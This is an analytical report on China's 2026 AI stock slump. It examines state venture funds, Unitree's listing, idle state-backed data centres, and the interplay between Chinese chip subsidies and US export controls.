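When Beijing names a priority industry, local governments rewrite their funds' instructions to favor it. Private fund managers follow because most of their new money comes from the state, and founders start companies in the industries where they can raise money. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines calling humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities responded with robot plans and dedicated funds. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese companies working on robots and other AI-controlled machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds of investment, according to Wang.

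The short deadlines make crowding worse. An investor who must sell within five years needs either another investor to buy the stake or strong stock market demand for the company's shares, and both are easiest to find in a popular field. One Chinese venture capitalist compared the AI market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever holds it when the drum stops loses. In such a market, a manager can reasonably overpay for a robot company if another buyer will soon pay more.

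In January 2026, the planning commission and three ministries tried to reduce the duplication by issuing what Yicai's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* describes as the first national rules on where these funds may invest. The rules discourage blindly following trends, require each province to draw up a list of priority fields, and encourage funds with overlapping purposes to merge. They also direct funds to choose industries that national catalogues mark as encouraged. Provinces can therefore still pick the same fields, including AI, and comply with the rules.

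Private investors might have crowded into AI anyway. Beraja and colleagues found that AI received 21% of private funds' investment and 23% of government funds', and that the two groups shared four of their top five industries by investment. The private funds may have copied the state, or both may have seen the same opportunity. Looking at who invested in each company first helps distinguish these explanations.

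### Did the funds choose badly?

Beraja and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company register and traced money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of ownership. They linked more than 90% of it to 45,419 companies that make goods or sell services, of which 9,623 were AI companies by their broad definition. They compared these companies with those that private funds had chosen and with AI companies that had no venture money, measuring performance by the number of AI software products each company had produced.

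Government funds chose companies with weaker records than private investors did. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies then increased their output faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023. They also did much better than companies with no venture funding, even after adjusting for different starting points. The economists find this hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply waste the money or give it to their friends.

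Fast growth is easier from a small base, though. A company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 24 grows by 300% but adds more products. The companies with private money still had more software at the end. Counting software products also doesn't show whether anyone bought them, and the economists did not measure what the funds earned. They say more evidence is needed on whether the results justify the spending, and SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of their work, calls the answer unclear.

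Local government funds did better than their reputation suggests. Private funds cluster on the richer coast, while government funds were spread more evenly across the country and so reached companies in places with few other investors. Companies with money from a government fund in their own region later produced more software than those whose government money came from elsewhere. The same was true of private funds, so nearby investors may know more about a company or give it more help. Some local bias in investment may therefore be useful, but that does not justify making a company open a factory it does not need.

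The finding most relevant to the crash is that private funds seem to have treated a government fund's choice of a particular company as a stamp of approval. Among AI companies with both government and private investors, about 71% received government money first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. This pattern was strongest for companies with little software to show, about which outsiders had the least other information.

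This is better evidence than one small investor's recollection, but it concerns professional investors in private companies up to 2023. It does not show that savers reacted the same way to shares on the STAR Market in 2026. It is also a correlation. Government funds may invest directly in companies that private investors were about to discover, or in companies whose political connections make them attractive.

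### The case of Unitree

Commentators on the crash mention Unitree more often than any other company. Founded in Hangzhou in 2016, it raised a modest first round and attracted little notice for several years. After the ministry issued its robot guidelines in November 2023, Unitree quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, and private investors including the delivery company Meituan. By its third main funding round, its shareholders included the Beijing Robotics Industry Investment Fund, the Shanghai Science and Technology Innovation Fund and the state conglomerate CITIC. Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and the investment arm of the carmaker Geely had also invested.

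Its robots danced on state television's Spring Festival gala in early 2025, and soon afterwards private trades in its shares reportedly valued the company at more than 15 billion yuan. It sought a valuation of 42 billion yuan when it applied to list on the STAR Market. The offer price of 150.80 yuan a share valued it at about 61 billion, and small investors applied for 8,000 times as many shares as were available to them.

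| Date | Price | Value of Unitree (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, after the gala | Private trades | More than 15 |
| Application to list | Company's target | 42 |
| August 2026, offer | 150.80 yuan | About 61 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 yuan | 444.9 |
| 19 August, close | About 845 yuan | About 342 |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 yuan | 239.3 |
| 2 September, during trading | Below 550 yuan | Below 223 |

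Unitree's shares opened at more than seven times the offer price and fell over 18% on the second day. By 2 September, the 11th day of trading, they had lost half their opening value, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). In late October, The Straits Times still reported that they had halved since trading began.

The company's profits did little to justify these prices. On 26 August the shares traded at about 877 times yearly earnings, compared with an industry average of 38.56 (Ma, 2026, *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*). On the same earnings, the offer price was more than 220 times profits and the opening price more than 1,600 times. Adjusted profit also fell by 53% to 40 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 (China Money Network, 2026, *Unitree's 45% Stock Drop Raises Bubble Concerns in China's IPO Market*), far more than the 17% fall D'Silva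 mentions. That quarter had ended more than four months before the listing, but buyers still paid 1,100 yuan.

The state helped Unitree grow by making robots a priority in its guidelines, buying stakes through its funds, and making the company famous on its television channel. It is much less certain that Unitree would have struggled for money without the state, because some of China's richest technology companies also invested.

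The state's part in the opening price is harder to establish, because buyers on the exchange set that price. Their first trades added about 384 billion of the 445 billion yuan. Other new technology shares had made similar gains, with the chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads rising by 700% and 400% on their debuts in 2025. Investors who had seen those gains had good reason to apply for Unitree shares at the offer price, whoever its other shareholders were. A successful applicant with the standard lot of 500 shares had a paper profit of nearly 475,000 yuan when trading opened.

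The supply of shares was also small. First-day trades totaled 23.16 billion yuan and covered 85% of the shares available for trading, which implies that only about 7% of the company was on the market. *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* (Zhang, 2026) quotes industry insiders who pointed to the scarcity value of the first humanoid-robot share. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in playing down the government's role, but the trading figures support the insiders' point. Investors who thought the price absurd could do little to bet against it, because China limits short-selling.

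State backing mattered to some buyers, such as Chen Wensheng, the small investor from Hainan. Nobody has measured how many others shared his view, or compared Unitree's first-day rise with a similar company's without state investors. The state investors had bought at far lower prices than he could. Even at 550 yuan a share, Unitree was worth more than 14 times its reported value after the 2025 gala, so the early backers, public and private, still had large gains on paper, while people who bought on the first morning had lost half their money.

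## State-backed data centres and idle computing capacity

Local governments support AI by buying stakes in companies and by paying for buildings and machines. Data centres provide the clearest evidence of overbuilding. Their operators earn money by renting out racks, the metal frames that hold the computers, or by selling time on the chips inside, which lose value even when idle.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

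Much of the construction is part of Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national programme that Beijing launched on 17 February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, calls it China's fourth national transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas.

The programme puts data centres in the west partly because electricity is cheaper there. Solar projects in the west sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. The west's colder climate also makes the machines cheaper to cool. Most customers are in the east, though, so the programme sends heavy computing work that can wait, such as training an AI model, to the west and keeps work that needs an immediate answer in the east.

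The planners named eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres. Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia are the remote hubs. The other four surround big cities: Beijing and Tianjin, Shanghai and its neighbours, Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu and Chongqing.

The programme aimed to raise China's total computing power to 300 EFLOPS (300 billion billion calculations a second) in 2025. The country had reached 268 by September 2024. Data was supposed to cross the network within 20 milliseconds by 2025. The government also wanted data centres to use at least 60% of their racks. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese government calls for 200 exaflops of data center compute by 2023* reported that this target was originally due at the end of 2023. A July 2024 plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set the same target for the end of 2025.

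By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan. The head of the National Data Administration, which coordinates the programme, said this had brought total spending to more than 200 billion yuan. State telecoms companies, Huawei and ByteDance were among the largest investors. Local governments set their own goals for computing power, some of them very ambitious. The Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia aims for 800 EFLOPS by 2027 on a less demanding measure, although all of Ningxia had only 31 EFLOPS on that measure at the end of 2024. Hanso doubts that the target is feasible.

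Less computing moved west than the name "Eastern Data, Western Compute" suggests. Irene and Nick, in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, cite a 2025 ranking of provinces by computing capacity in which the top three, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, are all in the east. They conclude that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds the largest individual clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Both can be true, since a province can rank high in total capacity with many medium-sized sites and no giant one. Ma adds that the national energy plan of June 2026 gives a newer reason to build in the west, because it treats computing as a use for wind and solar power that the western grid cannot absorb.

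### The local subsidies

Local governments control land, so they often start by offering a cheap site. A Beijing telecoms association complained in 2025 that builders were choosing sites for cheap land and electricity rather than nearby demand. The Strategist reports that many governments also reduce rents and taxes and help with housing. Shaanxi province spent millions of yuan subsidising 22 large data centres and three big-data parks in the hope of becoming a hub.

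The chips cost far more than the land. To help with that cost, some cities have a state-owned company buy the servers and supply computing to local businesses, so AI companies don't have to buy their own. Centres that use Chinese chips can also get discounted electricity.

Local special bonds and very long-term central government treasury bonds pay for some of the construction. Much of the cost of local centres falls on financing vehicles, companies that cities set up to borrow on their behalf. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) warns that these companies are already heavily indebted and that further losses on computing would make their debts worse.

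Computing vouchers go to the users of computing power instead of the builders of data centres. Cities began issuing them in 2023, and a company can often combine vouchers from its province, city and district. Some places have added vouchers for AI models, data and text collections. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment-promotion site, reports that some recipients set up little more than a shell subsidiary in the city and keep their staff and technology elsewhere.

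Vouchers can also work against the national programme. Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than many poorer places, which gives customers another reason to stay near the big cities. Meanwhile, poorer western governments subsidise the empty buildings. Zhongwei has started to correct this by paying builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

### The rush of 2023 and 2024

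Companies began stockpiling AI chips in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation cited in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

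Reuters searched government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. In the same report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters counted 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

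Officials had received early warnings. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, said many places were building data centres to suit equipment suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand. Che reported the warning in *Tech war* that October, along with an HSBC analyst's view that some government-backed centres were too small or too far from the largest cities.

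China kept building intelligent computing centres, going from 60 in 2023 to nearly 150 in late 2024 and more than 500 by June 2026. Nearly 400 more were planned or under construction in both late 2024 and June 2026, so new projects seem to have roughly replaced the completed ones. The counts come from different bodies, however, and may use different definitions.

Some of the newest projects are in very small places. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a coastal town in the southern city of Dongguan, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island in July 2026. Jiashan county, near Shanghai, had already opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre. Also in July, work began on a 5.1 billion yuan centre in Qingyang, one of the western clusters with the most empty racks.

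### How much capacity is idle

Estimates agree that many centres are mostly idle, though they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Period | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of racks in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | Published May 2025 | 34–41% | Hanso |
| Utilisation of data centres, according to four Reuters sources | July 2025 | 20–30% | Malay Mail |
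| Share of available AI chip-hours that customers used | 2025 | 36.8% | Huxiu |
| Average utilisation of intelligent computing centres, estimated by the server maker Inspur | Published by mid-2026 | About 30% | Huxiu |
| New computing capacity standing idle, according to Chinese media | Early 2025 | Up to 80% | TechRadar |

The last figure is the most widely repeated and the least reliable. JPMorgan recently reported a similar one, that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. In *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), 心智观察所 objected that this counts ordinary data centres, which may only host websites or store files, together with centres built for AI, but accepted that many local AI centres have few users.

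The commentary also distinguishes five meanings of "utilisation": whether the racks contain equipment, whether that equipment is switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work advances the training of a model, and how much of it customers pay for. These measures can differ widely. At one western centre, fewer than half the racks held equipment, and the installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time. If each rack would hold the same number of servers, the site was delivering less than 15% of its full capacity.

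The official 60% target uses the easiest of these tests to pass. A glossary from Beijing's city government defines a data centre's utilisation rate as the number of racks in use divided by the total. A centre with 60% of its racks in use, and the chips in those racks busy half the time, would meet the target while using 30% of its capacity.

### What idleness does to costs

Low utilisation is expensive because most of a centre's costs are fixed. The western centre above was designed for about 1,000 chips and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Suppose a 1,000-chip centre has a fixed cost of 30 million yuan a year. It would pay that amount whether customers used all 8.76 million available chip-hours or none.

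At 60% utilisation, customers use 5.26 million chip-hours, and each hour must bring in 5.71 yuan to cover the running costs. At 25%, they use only 2.19 million, and each must bring in 13.70 yuan, 2.4 times as much. Idle chips use less electricity, so the real difference is somewhat smaller. The example also leaves out the large fixed cost of buying the chips.

The half-empty centre can't charge 2.4 times the market price, since customers would go to a fuller one. It usually accepts the market price and loses money on every hour it sells. For a local centre, a city-owned company often covers the loss. Huxiu describes a western computing park that was losing tens of millions of yuan a year.

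### Why the customers did not come

The savings from cheap power were smaller than the planners suggested. The planning commission said electricity could make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude construction and chips. In a ChinaTalk estimate for a large AI data centre, electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost over three years. At that share, cutting the electricity price from 0.43 to 0.19 yuan would save less than 3% of the total. Staff are also hard to find at remote sites. In 2021, northern, eastern and southern China had 87.5% of the country's specialists in running data centres.

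Sending the data can cost more than the cheaper western power saves. A private one-gigabit-per-second line from west to east costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is 75% of the total cost of some computing jobs. Some routes are also indirect. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou, then south-east to Xi'an, before heading for the coast. Many western centres still missed the 20-millisecond latency target in July 2025, according to a project manager at a server company. Some ended up mainly storing files, and analysts began calling the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

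Many centres contain a mix of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. The two kinds need different software, so operators find it hard to combine them into one large system. Government-backed centres were often under pressure to use Chinese hardware. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so customers with other models had to go elsewhere for Nvidia chips.

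Demand then shifted from training models to running them. Builders in 2023 and 2024 expected hundreds of companies to train their own large models, which keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and can be done far from any user. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model and needed much less computing. Many companies stopped training their own models and adapted DeepSeek's instead. Sixth Tone reports that of the 144 companies that registered in China in 2024 to develop large models, only about 10% were still actively investing in large-scale training by the following year. Running a finished model to answer users, known as inference, works best close to those users, but many of the new centres were far away.

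Governments kept building even after these problems became obvious, because superiors judge officials partly on investment and capacity. Companies care about whether a chip is available when they need one and how much it costs to produce an answer. Huxiu points out that nothing links these two sets of figures. The server company's manager told Reuters that investors and local governments also expected the government and state-owned companies to act as buyers.

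### Limits on approval, and ways round them

The July 2024 plan introduced a rule that a city should "in principle" not plan new clusters or large data centres if its existing centres have been running for more than a year and fewer than half their racks are full. It also set a target for the hub regions to receive at least 60% of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

In early 2025, the planning commission began a nationwide assessment. The commission looked more closely at projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that a new project would need a contract with a buyer for its computing power and a minimum utilisation ratio, but did not specify the ratio. The contract is the more useful condition, because a new centre has no utilisation record and its sponsors can promise any figure.

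Beijing wants to pool the computing power of existing centres in a national network and sell it like a cloud service. The industry ministry is working on the network with the three state telecoms companies and aims to have standard connections between public centres by 2028. The 15th Five-Year Plan supports the network and encourages governments to buy or lease computing power, experts wrote for DigiChina.

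A network could send non-urgent jobs to chips that would otherwise be idle at night. It can't fill an empty rack, make an old chip suitable for a new model or remove the delay caused by the distance between Gansu and Shanghai. Analysts told Reuters in 2025 that they were sceptical of the idea, and the mix of chips was one of the main obstacles.

Some cities still get round the approval limits by using private builders or having state companies buy servers. According to the investment-promotion article, which followed a Xinhua warning in May 2026, cities also make the private builder responsible for attracting other businesses, so the centre is formally private but carries out a government plan. A manager at a state company in eastern China said that buying servers got round the regulations and eased the company's cash flow.

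Buying servers without a building is easier to get past a regulator, but it leaves the state company with the part of a data centre that becomes obsolete fastest. Accountants spread the cost of an AI chip over four or five years, while a new generation comes out about every two years. An empty factory holds its value better than an unused server, which will be worth very little by the time customers come.

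### The 2 trillion yuan plan

While cities looked for ways round Beijing's limits, the central government was reportedly preparing to build much more itself. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that China would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a connected network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, using mainly Chinese chips. The money would come mostly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some from bank loans and private capital. With planned work on the power grid, the total would be at least 5 trillion yuan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still at an early stage and could change.

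The consultancy Trivium China replied the next day in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), pointing out that officials had mentioned 2 trillion yuan over five years in January 2025, when three government bodies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. Trivium also called the figure "peanuts". It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the biggest American cloud companies were expected to invest $760 billion in 2026.

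Trivium is right that the number was public. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reported it as 400 billion yuan a year. But the two plans may not cover the same things. The 2025 guidelines, as CSET describes them, aim to make most of China's data searchable through a single national catalogue by 2029 and accessible over secure networks. Officials were also estimating how much investment the project would attract from any source, whereas Bloomberg described data centres that the state would mostly pay for. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, the total is old but the use of central government debt to pay for data centres on this scale would be new.

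The comparison with America is fair but incomplete, because the 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres cost less to build in China. Earlier state spending is a more relevant comparison for judging local overbuilding. At 400 billion yuan a year, the state would be spending about 16 times the 24.7 billion that Reuters found in procurement documents for 2024, though those documents probably miss some spending. Central planners might choose better sites than mayors did, but they would be adding a great deal of capacity to a system that was using about a third of what it had.

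### Idle centres during a shortage

Some of the largest buyers of computing power say there isn't enough. In May 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the cards in its servers were idle, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). Wu had a reason to emphasise demand, because he had just suggested that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had promised. Still, companies rarely raise such budgets while their own machines are idle. In November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, a manager at Tencent's cloud business said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply and that computing rentals had risen 62% in a year.

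The national figures may include little information about these companies. Customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion AI chip-hours available in 2025. About 434,000 chips running all year would provide that 3.8 billion. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 alone. The count of available hours therefore probably leaves out many of the chips that large companies run for themselves.

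Idle chips in one centre also cannot replace missing ones in another, because computing power differs too much from place to place. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told the same November conference that surplus and shortage exist side by side. Training needs large groups of connected chips, while inference often needs small ones. Capacity that is tight at busy hours sits idle at other times. Cheap power is found in places without enough customers, while power is short where the customers are.

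The chip shortage also leaves some data-centre space empty. Huxiu estimates that China needs at least 4.2 million domestic AI chips in 2026, about 1.6 million more than SMIC can supply. A city can put up a building in less than a year and then wait much longer for chips. At one western park, a hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips had equipment in fewer than 20% of its racks. The other racks may be empty as much for lack of chips as for lack of customers, and rack-based utilisation figures do not distinguish between the two causes. The shortage is also part of the reason large companies rent chips abroad.

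*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 sites building by building and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. It attributes this to the industry's origins in serving many small customers, whereas AI companies want whole buildings. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's completed data-centre capacity, nearly all of it rented.

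Western data centres can succeed when large tenants want to be there. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap power and is close to Beijing, and it has attracted several of the largest technology companies. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes data centres replacing potato farms there. Huxiu says Ulanqab's capacity grew more than tenfold in a year to 12.5 gigawatts, but that compares capacity running in 2025 with capacity running or planned in 2026.

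The glut therefore still existed in 2026, but mainly in local centres with unsuitable chips, poor connections or few nearby customers. Growing demand may bring some of them into use. Sixth Tone compares them with the unused fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which later carried much of the internet's growth. The buildings and power connections could likewise be used later, but the chips will be out of date within a few years.

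### Could idle centres have moved share prices?

Losses at these centres could not directly lower the STAR 50. Local governments, financing vehicles and private investors own many of the idle sites, and most of these owners are not publicly traded. Several of the largest commercial landlords have never listed either. The state telecoms companies, which own about a third of national capacity, are listed, but not on the STAR Market, and they earn most of their money from phone and internet services. Even if all the 200 billion yuan linked to the hubs by mid-2024 had become worthless, the loss would have been about $30 billion, roughly 6% of the $480 billion lost in the crash.

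A link through suppliers is more plausible, since a company that sells chips or servers to a local data centre records the sale whether or not anyone uses them. Subsidised construction could therefore have raised listed companies' profits during the boom, and investors might have sold their shares when they realised that cities could not keep buying. High share prices relative to profits would have magnified the effect. At 250 times profits, $480 billion of market value corresponds to less than $2 billion of yearly profit, so even a modest loss of orders could have caused a large fall in market value.

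There is little sign that this had happened when the fall began. Cities were still starting large projects in July 2026, and chip companies reported strong results in August. Investors may have been worried about later years, but nobody has shown how much of the chipmakers' revenue came from local governments.

News about idle centres also does little to explain when share prices fell. Reports of a glut were common by October 2024, and Reuters published its 20% to 30% estimate in July 2025, but share prices kept rising for almost another year. The argument over JPMorgan's 80% figure was spreading among people in the Chinese AI industry around 1 July 2026, the day the fall began. That could have unsettled some investors, but Reuters found no obvious trigger, and a disputed version of old news seems unlikely to have set off the selling.

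Shares in VNET, a US-listed data-centre landlord, rose by up to 17% in premarket trading when Bloomberg reported the state's 2 trillion yuan plan. They had risen by more than 25% in May, after Alibaba and Tencent described their own spending. Two days of trading are limited evidence, but they suggest that investors in data-centre companies cared at least as much about orders from private technology companies as about the state's plans.

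## State support for Chinese AI chips

Beijing funds Chinese chipmakers, mostly through a national investment fund, and steers data centres towards Chinese chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market. Although the two governments had opposite aims, both led investors to expect higher sales from Chinese chipmakers. By the autumn of 2026, the chipmakers had made many of those sales, but their share prices had still fallen.

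Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, three of the listed companies at the centre of the boom, design AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. A fourth, CXMT, makes DRAM, the short-term memory in servers, phones and computers.

### The Big Fund

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, dates from 2014. Its main initial backers were the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank that lends to support government policy.

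The fund has raised money in three phases. Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan and drew in more than 500 billion from local funds and private-equity funds, according to 环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*. It invested in chip design, manufacturing, packaging and testing. Phase II raised 204.2 billion yuan in 2019 and focused more on equipment, parts and materials, where China depended most on foreign suppliers. Phase III, registered on 24 May 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined.

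Phase III of the Big Fund has 19 shareholders. The Ministry of Finance holds 17.44% and the China Development Bank's investment arm holds 10.47%, according to TechNode (2024). Those stakes come to about 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. Six big state-owned banks together contributed the most, 114 billion yuan. Commercial banks had never invested in the fund before, according to 鄒's *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期*. New banking rules had made this easier by lowering the capital a bank must hold against a policy investment that the State Council has approved.

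Most of the companies Wang lists as Phase I investments make chips or chipmaking tools. They include SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. Companies that only design accelerators therefore benefit mainly through the factories that produce their chips. In June 2026 the Big Fund also became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). SMIC's filing on the deal shows that the company issued new shares to the fund and four Beijing investors in exchange for assets rather than cash.

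The state backed the memory chipmaker CXMT when private investors stayed away. In 2016 they considered memory chips too risky because factories were expensive and South Korean companies were so far ahead. The city of Hefei took 80% of the project's first phase, the South China Morning Post reported. By the time CXMT listed in July 2026, state-owned shareholders held 36.29%, Baptista reported for Reuters, citing the company's prospectus.

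Phase II of the Big Fund still owned 7.74% of CXMT at the end of September, according to *长鑫科技Q3归母净利润544.35亿元，同比扭亏、环比增长3.01%，拟最高20亿元回购公司股份* (卜, 2026). At the share price of 30 October, that stake was worth about 220 billion yuan, more than Phase II raised for all its investments. The investment is hard to call a waste, even though the gain is unrealized and the fund could hardly sell so many shares without pushing the price down.

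When news of the fund's Phase III came out in May 2024, an index of Chinese chip shares rose by more than 3%, its biggest daily gain in over a month, Taipei Times (2024) reported. This supports the idea that investors treat state backing as good news. But the gain was small compared with the STAR 50's 64% rise in the first half of 2026, even though Phase III was the largest chip fund China had ever set up.

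### Rules on which chips data centres use

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips and cancel planned purchases. One site in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips stopped work, according to investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips*. Most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, so the guidance could apply to a large part of the market.

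The 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026 would add to this demand because it also relies mainly on Chinese chips. A chipmaker with a protected customer of that size can borrow, order parts and hire engineers with more confidence. Investors can also price in future orders, some of which may never come if the plan shrinks.

In November 2025, China began offering electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centres that use Chinese chips. According to The Strategist, the discount is meant to offset the extra energy that less advanced chips use for the same work. With the full 50% discount, a data centre's power bill would be the same if its Chinese chips used twice as much electricity as Nvidia's.

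The electricity discount is probably a weaker measure than the purchasing rule, which gives state-funded data centres no choice. Halving the electricity bill saves a large AI data centre only about 2.5% of its total costs, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of electricity costs. That won't persuade a company that badly wants Nvidia chips to switch.

### How American controls work on the same market

American companies need a US government licence to sell AI chips above a certain performance level to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, and Washington later restricted some of those too. These restrictions help Chinese chipmakers much as a Beijing rule favouring local chips would, because customers who can't get the best foreign chips have more reason to try local ones.

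Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the market for AI accelerators and Huawei had 28%, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon, another listed chipmaker, 3%.

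Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in those six months, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments grew by at most about 270,000, to 572,000. That left plenty of room for other suppliers to grow, and nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC follows shipped more than before. Huawei gained the most but isn't listed on any stock exchange, so investors who wanted to bet on Chinese accelerators had to buy shares in its smaller rivals. This may have helped push up those companies' share prices.

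These market shares count chips, not computing power. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products made up the 34%, or whether they included the company's most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

The controls hurt Chinese chipmakers too. They keep CXMT from buying advanced equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, making it harder for CXMT to catch up with its foreign rivals. Shortages of manufacturing capacity, packaging and the fast memory used beside AI chips also limit accelerator production. American policy has given Chinese accelerator makers more customers while making it harder for them to produce enough chips.

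### Separating Beijing's effect from Washington's

American controls at first stopped Nvidia from selling its powerful H200 chip in China, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow it. This change is the best available test of whether Washington was the only obstacle, because if it had been, sales should then have recovered. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by then Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese companies also needed their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips that met the American rules, according to 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*.

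Nvidia's shipments fell steeply in the following six months, so Beijing was probably responsible for much of the protection that Chinese chipmakers had in 2026. The evidence isn't conclusive, because American licence conditions may also have slowed sales, and the most advanced chips remained off limits throughout.

American controls probably mattered more before the reported guidance on state-funded data centres. Cambricon had already made a profit of about 1.6 billion yuan on revenue of 4.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The guidance can't have caused that growth, though customers may have anticipated it. Moore Threads grew later, so the guidance may explain more of its growth. Its revenue rose from about 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.55 billion a year later, but it also had a new chip to sell, so policy doesn't explain the whole increase.

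Adding up the effects of American and Chinese policy as if they were separate would be misleading, because each government reacted to the other. Beijing would have found it much harder to turn Chinese companies away from Nvidia if they could have relied on getting its best chips. American export controls made that supply uncertain and gave Beijing a reason to pay for a replacement.

CXMT's nine-month revenue rose more than eightfold, mainly because AI data centres around the world were buying more memory than manufacturers could make. South Korean rivals benefited from the same shortage. *长鑫科技第三季度营收超千亿，但净利润环比仅增长3%* (郑, 2026) reports that operating profit rose by 632% at SK Hynix and 783% at Samsung in the third quarter. Chinese purchasing rules for accelerators can't have caused those increases. The Chinese state contributed to CXMT's growth by paying for factories years earlier, so the company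 had memory to sell when prices rose.

### What the chipmakers earned

The third-quarter results came out in October 2026, in the middle of the crash. Most of them were very good.

| Company | Revenue, January–September 2026 | Net profit, January–September 2026 | Gain on first day of trading | Later fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9.5 billion yuan, up 107% | 3.7 billion yuan | Listed in 2020 | 37% from late June to 23 October |
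| Moore Threads | 3.3 billion yuan, up 319% | 38 million yuan | About 400% | About half from July to late October |
| MetaX | About 2.8 billion yuan | 590–720 million yuan (company forecast) | About 700% | About half from July to late October |
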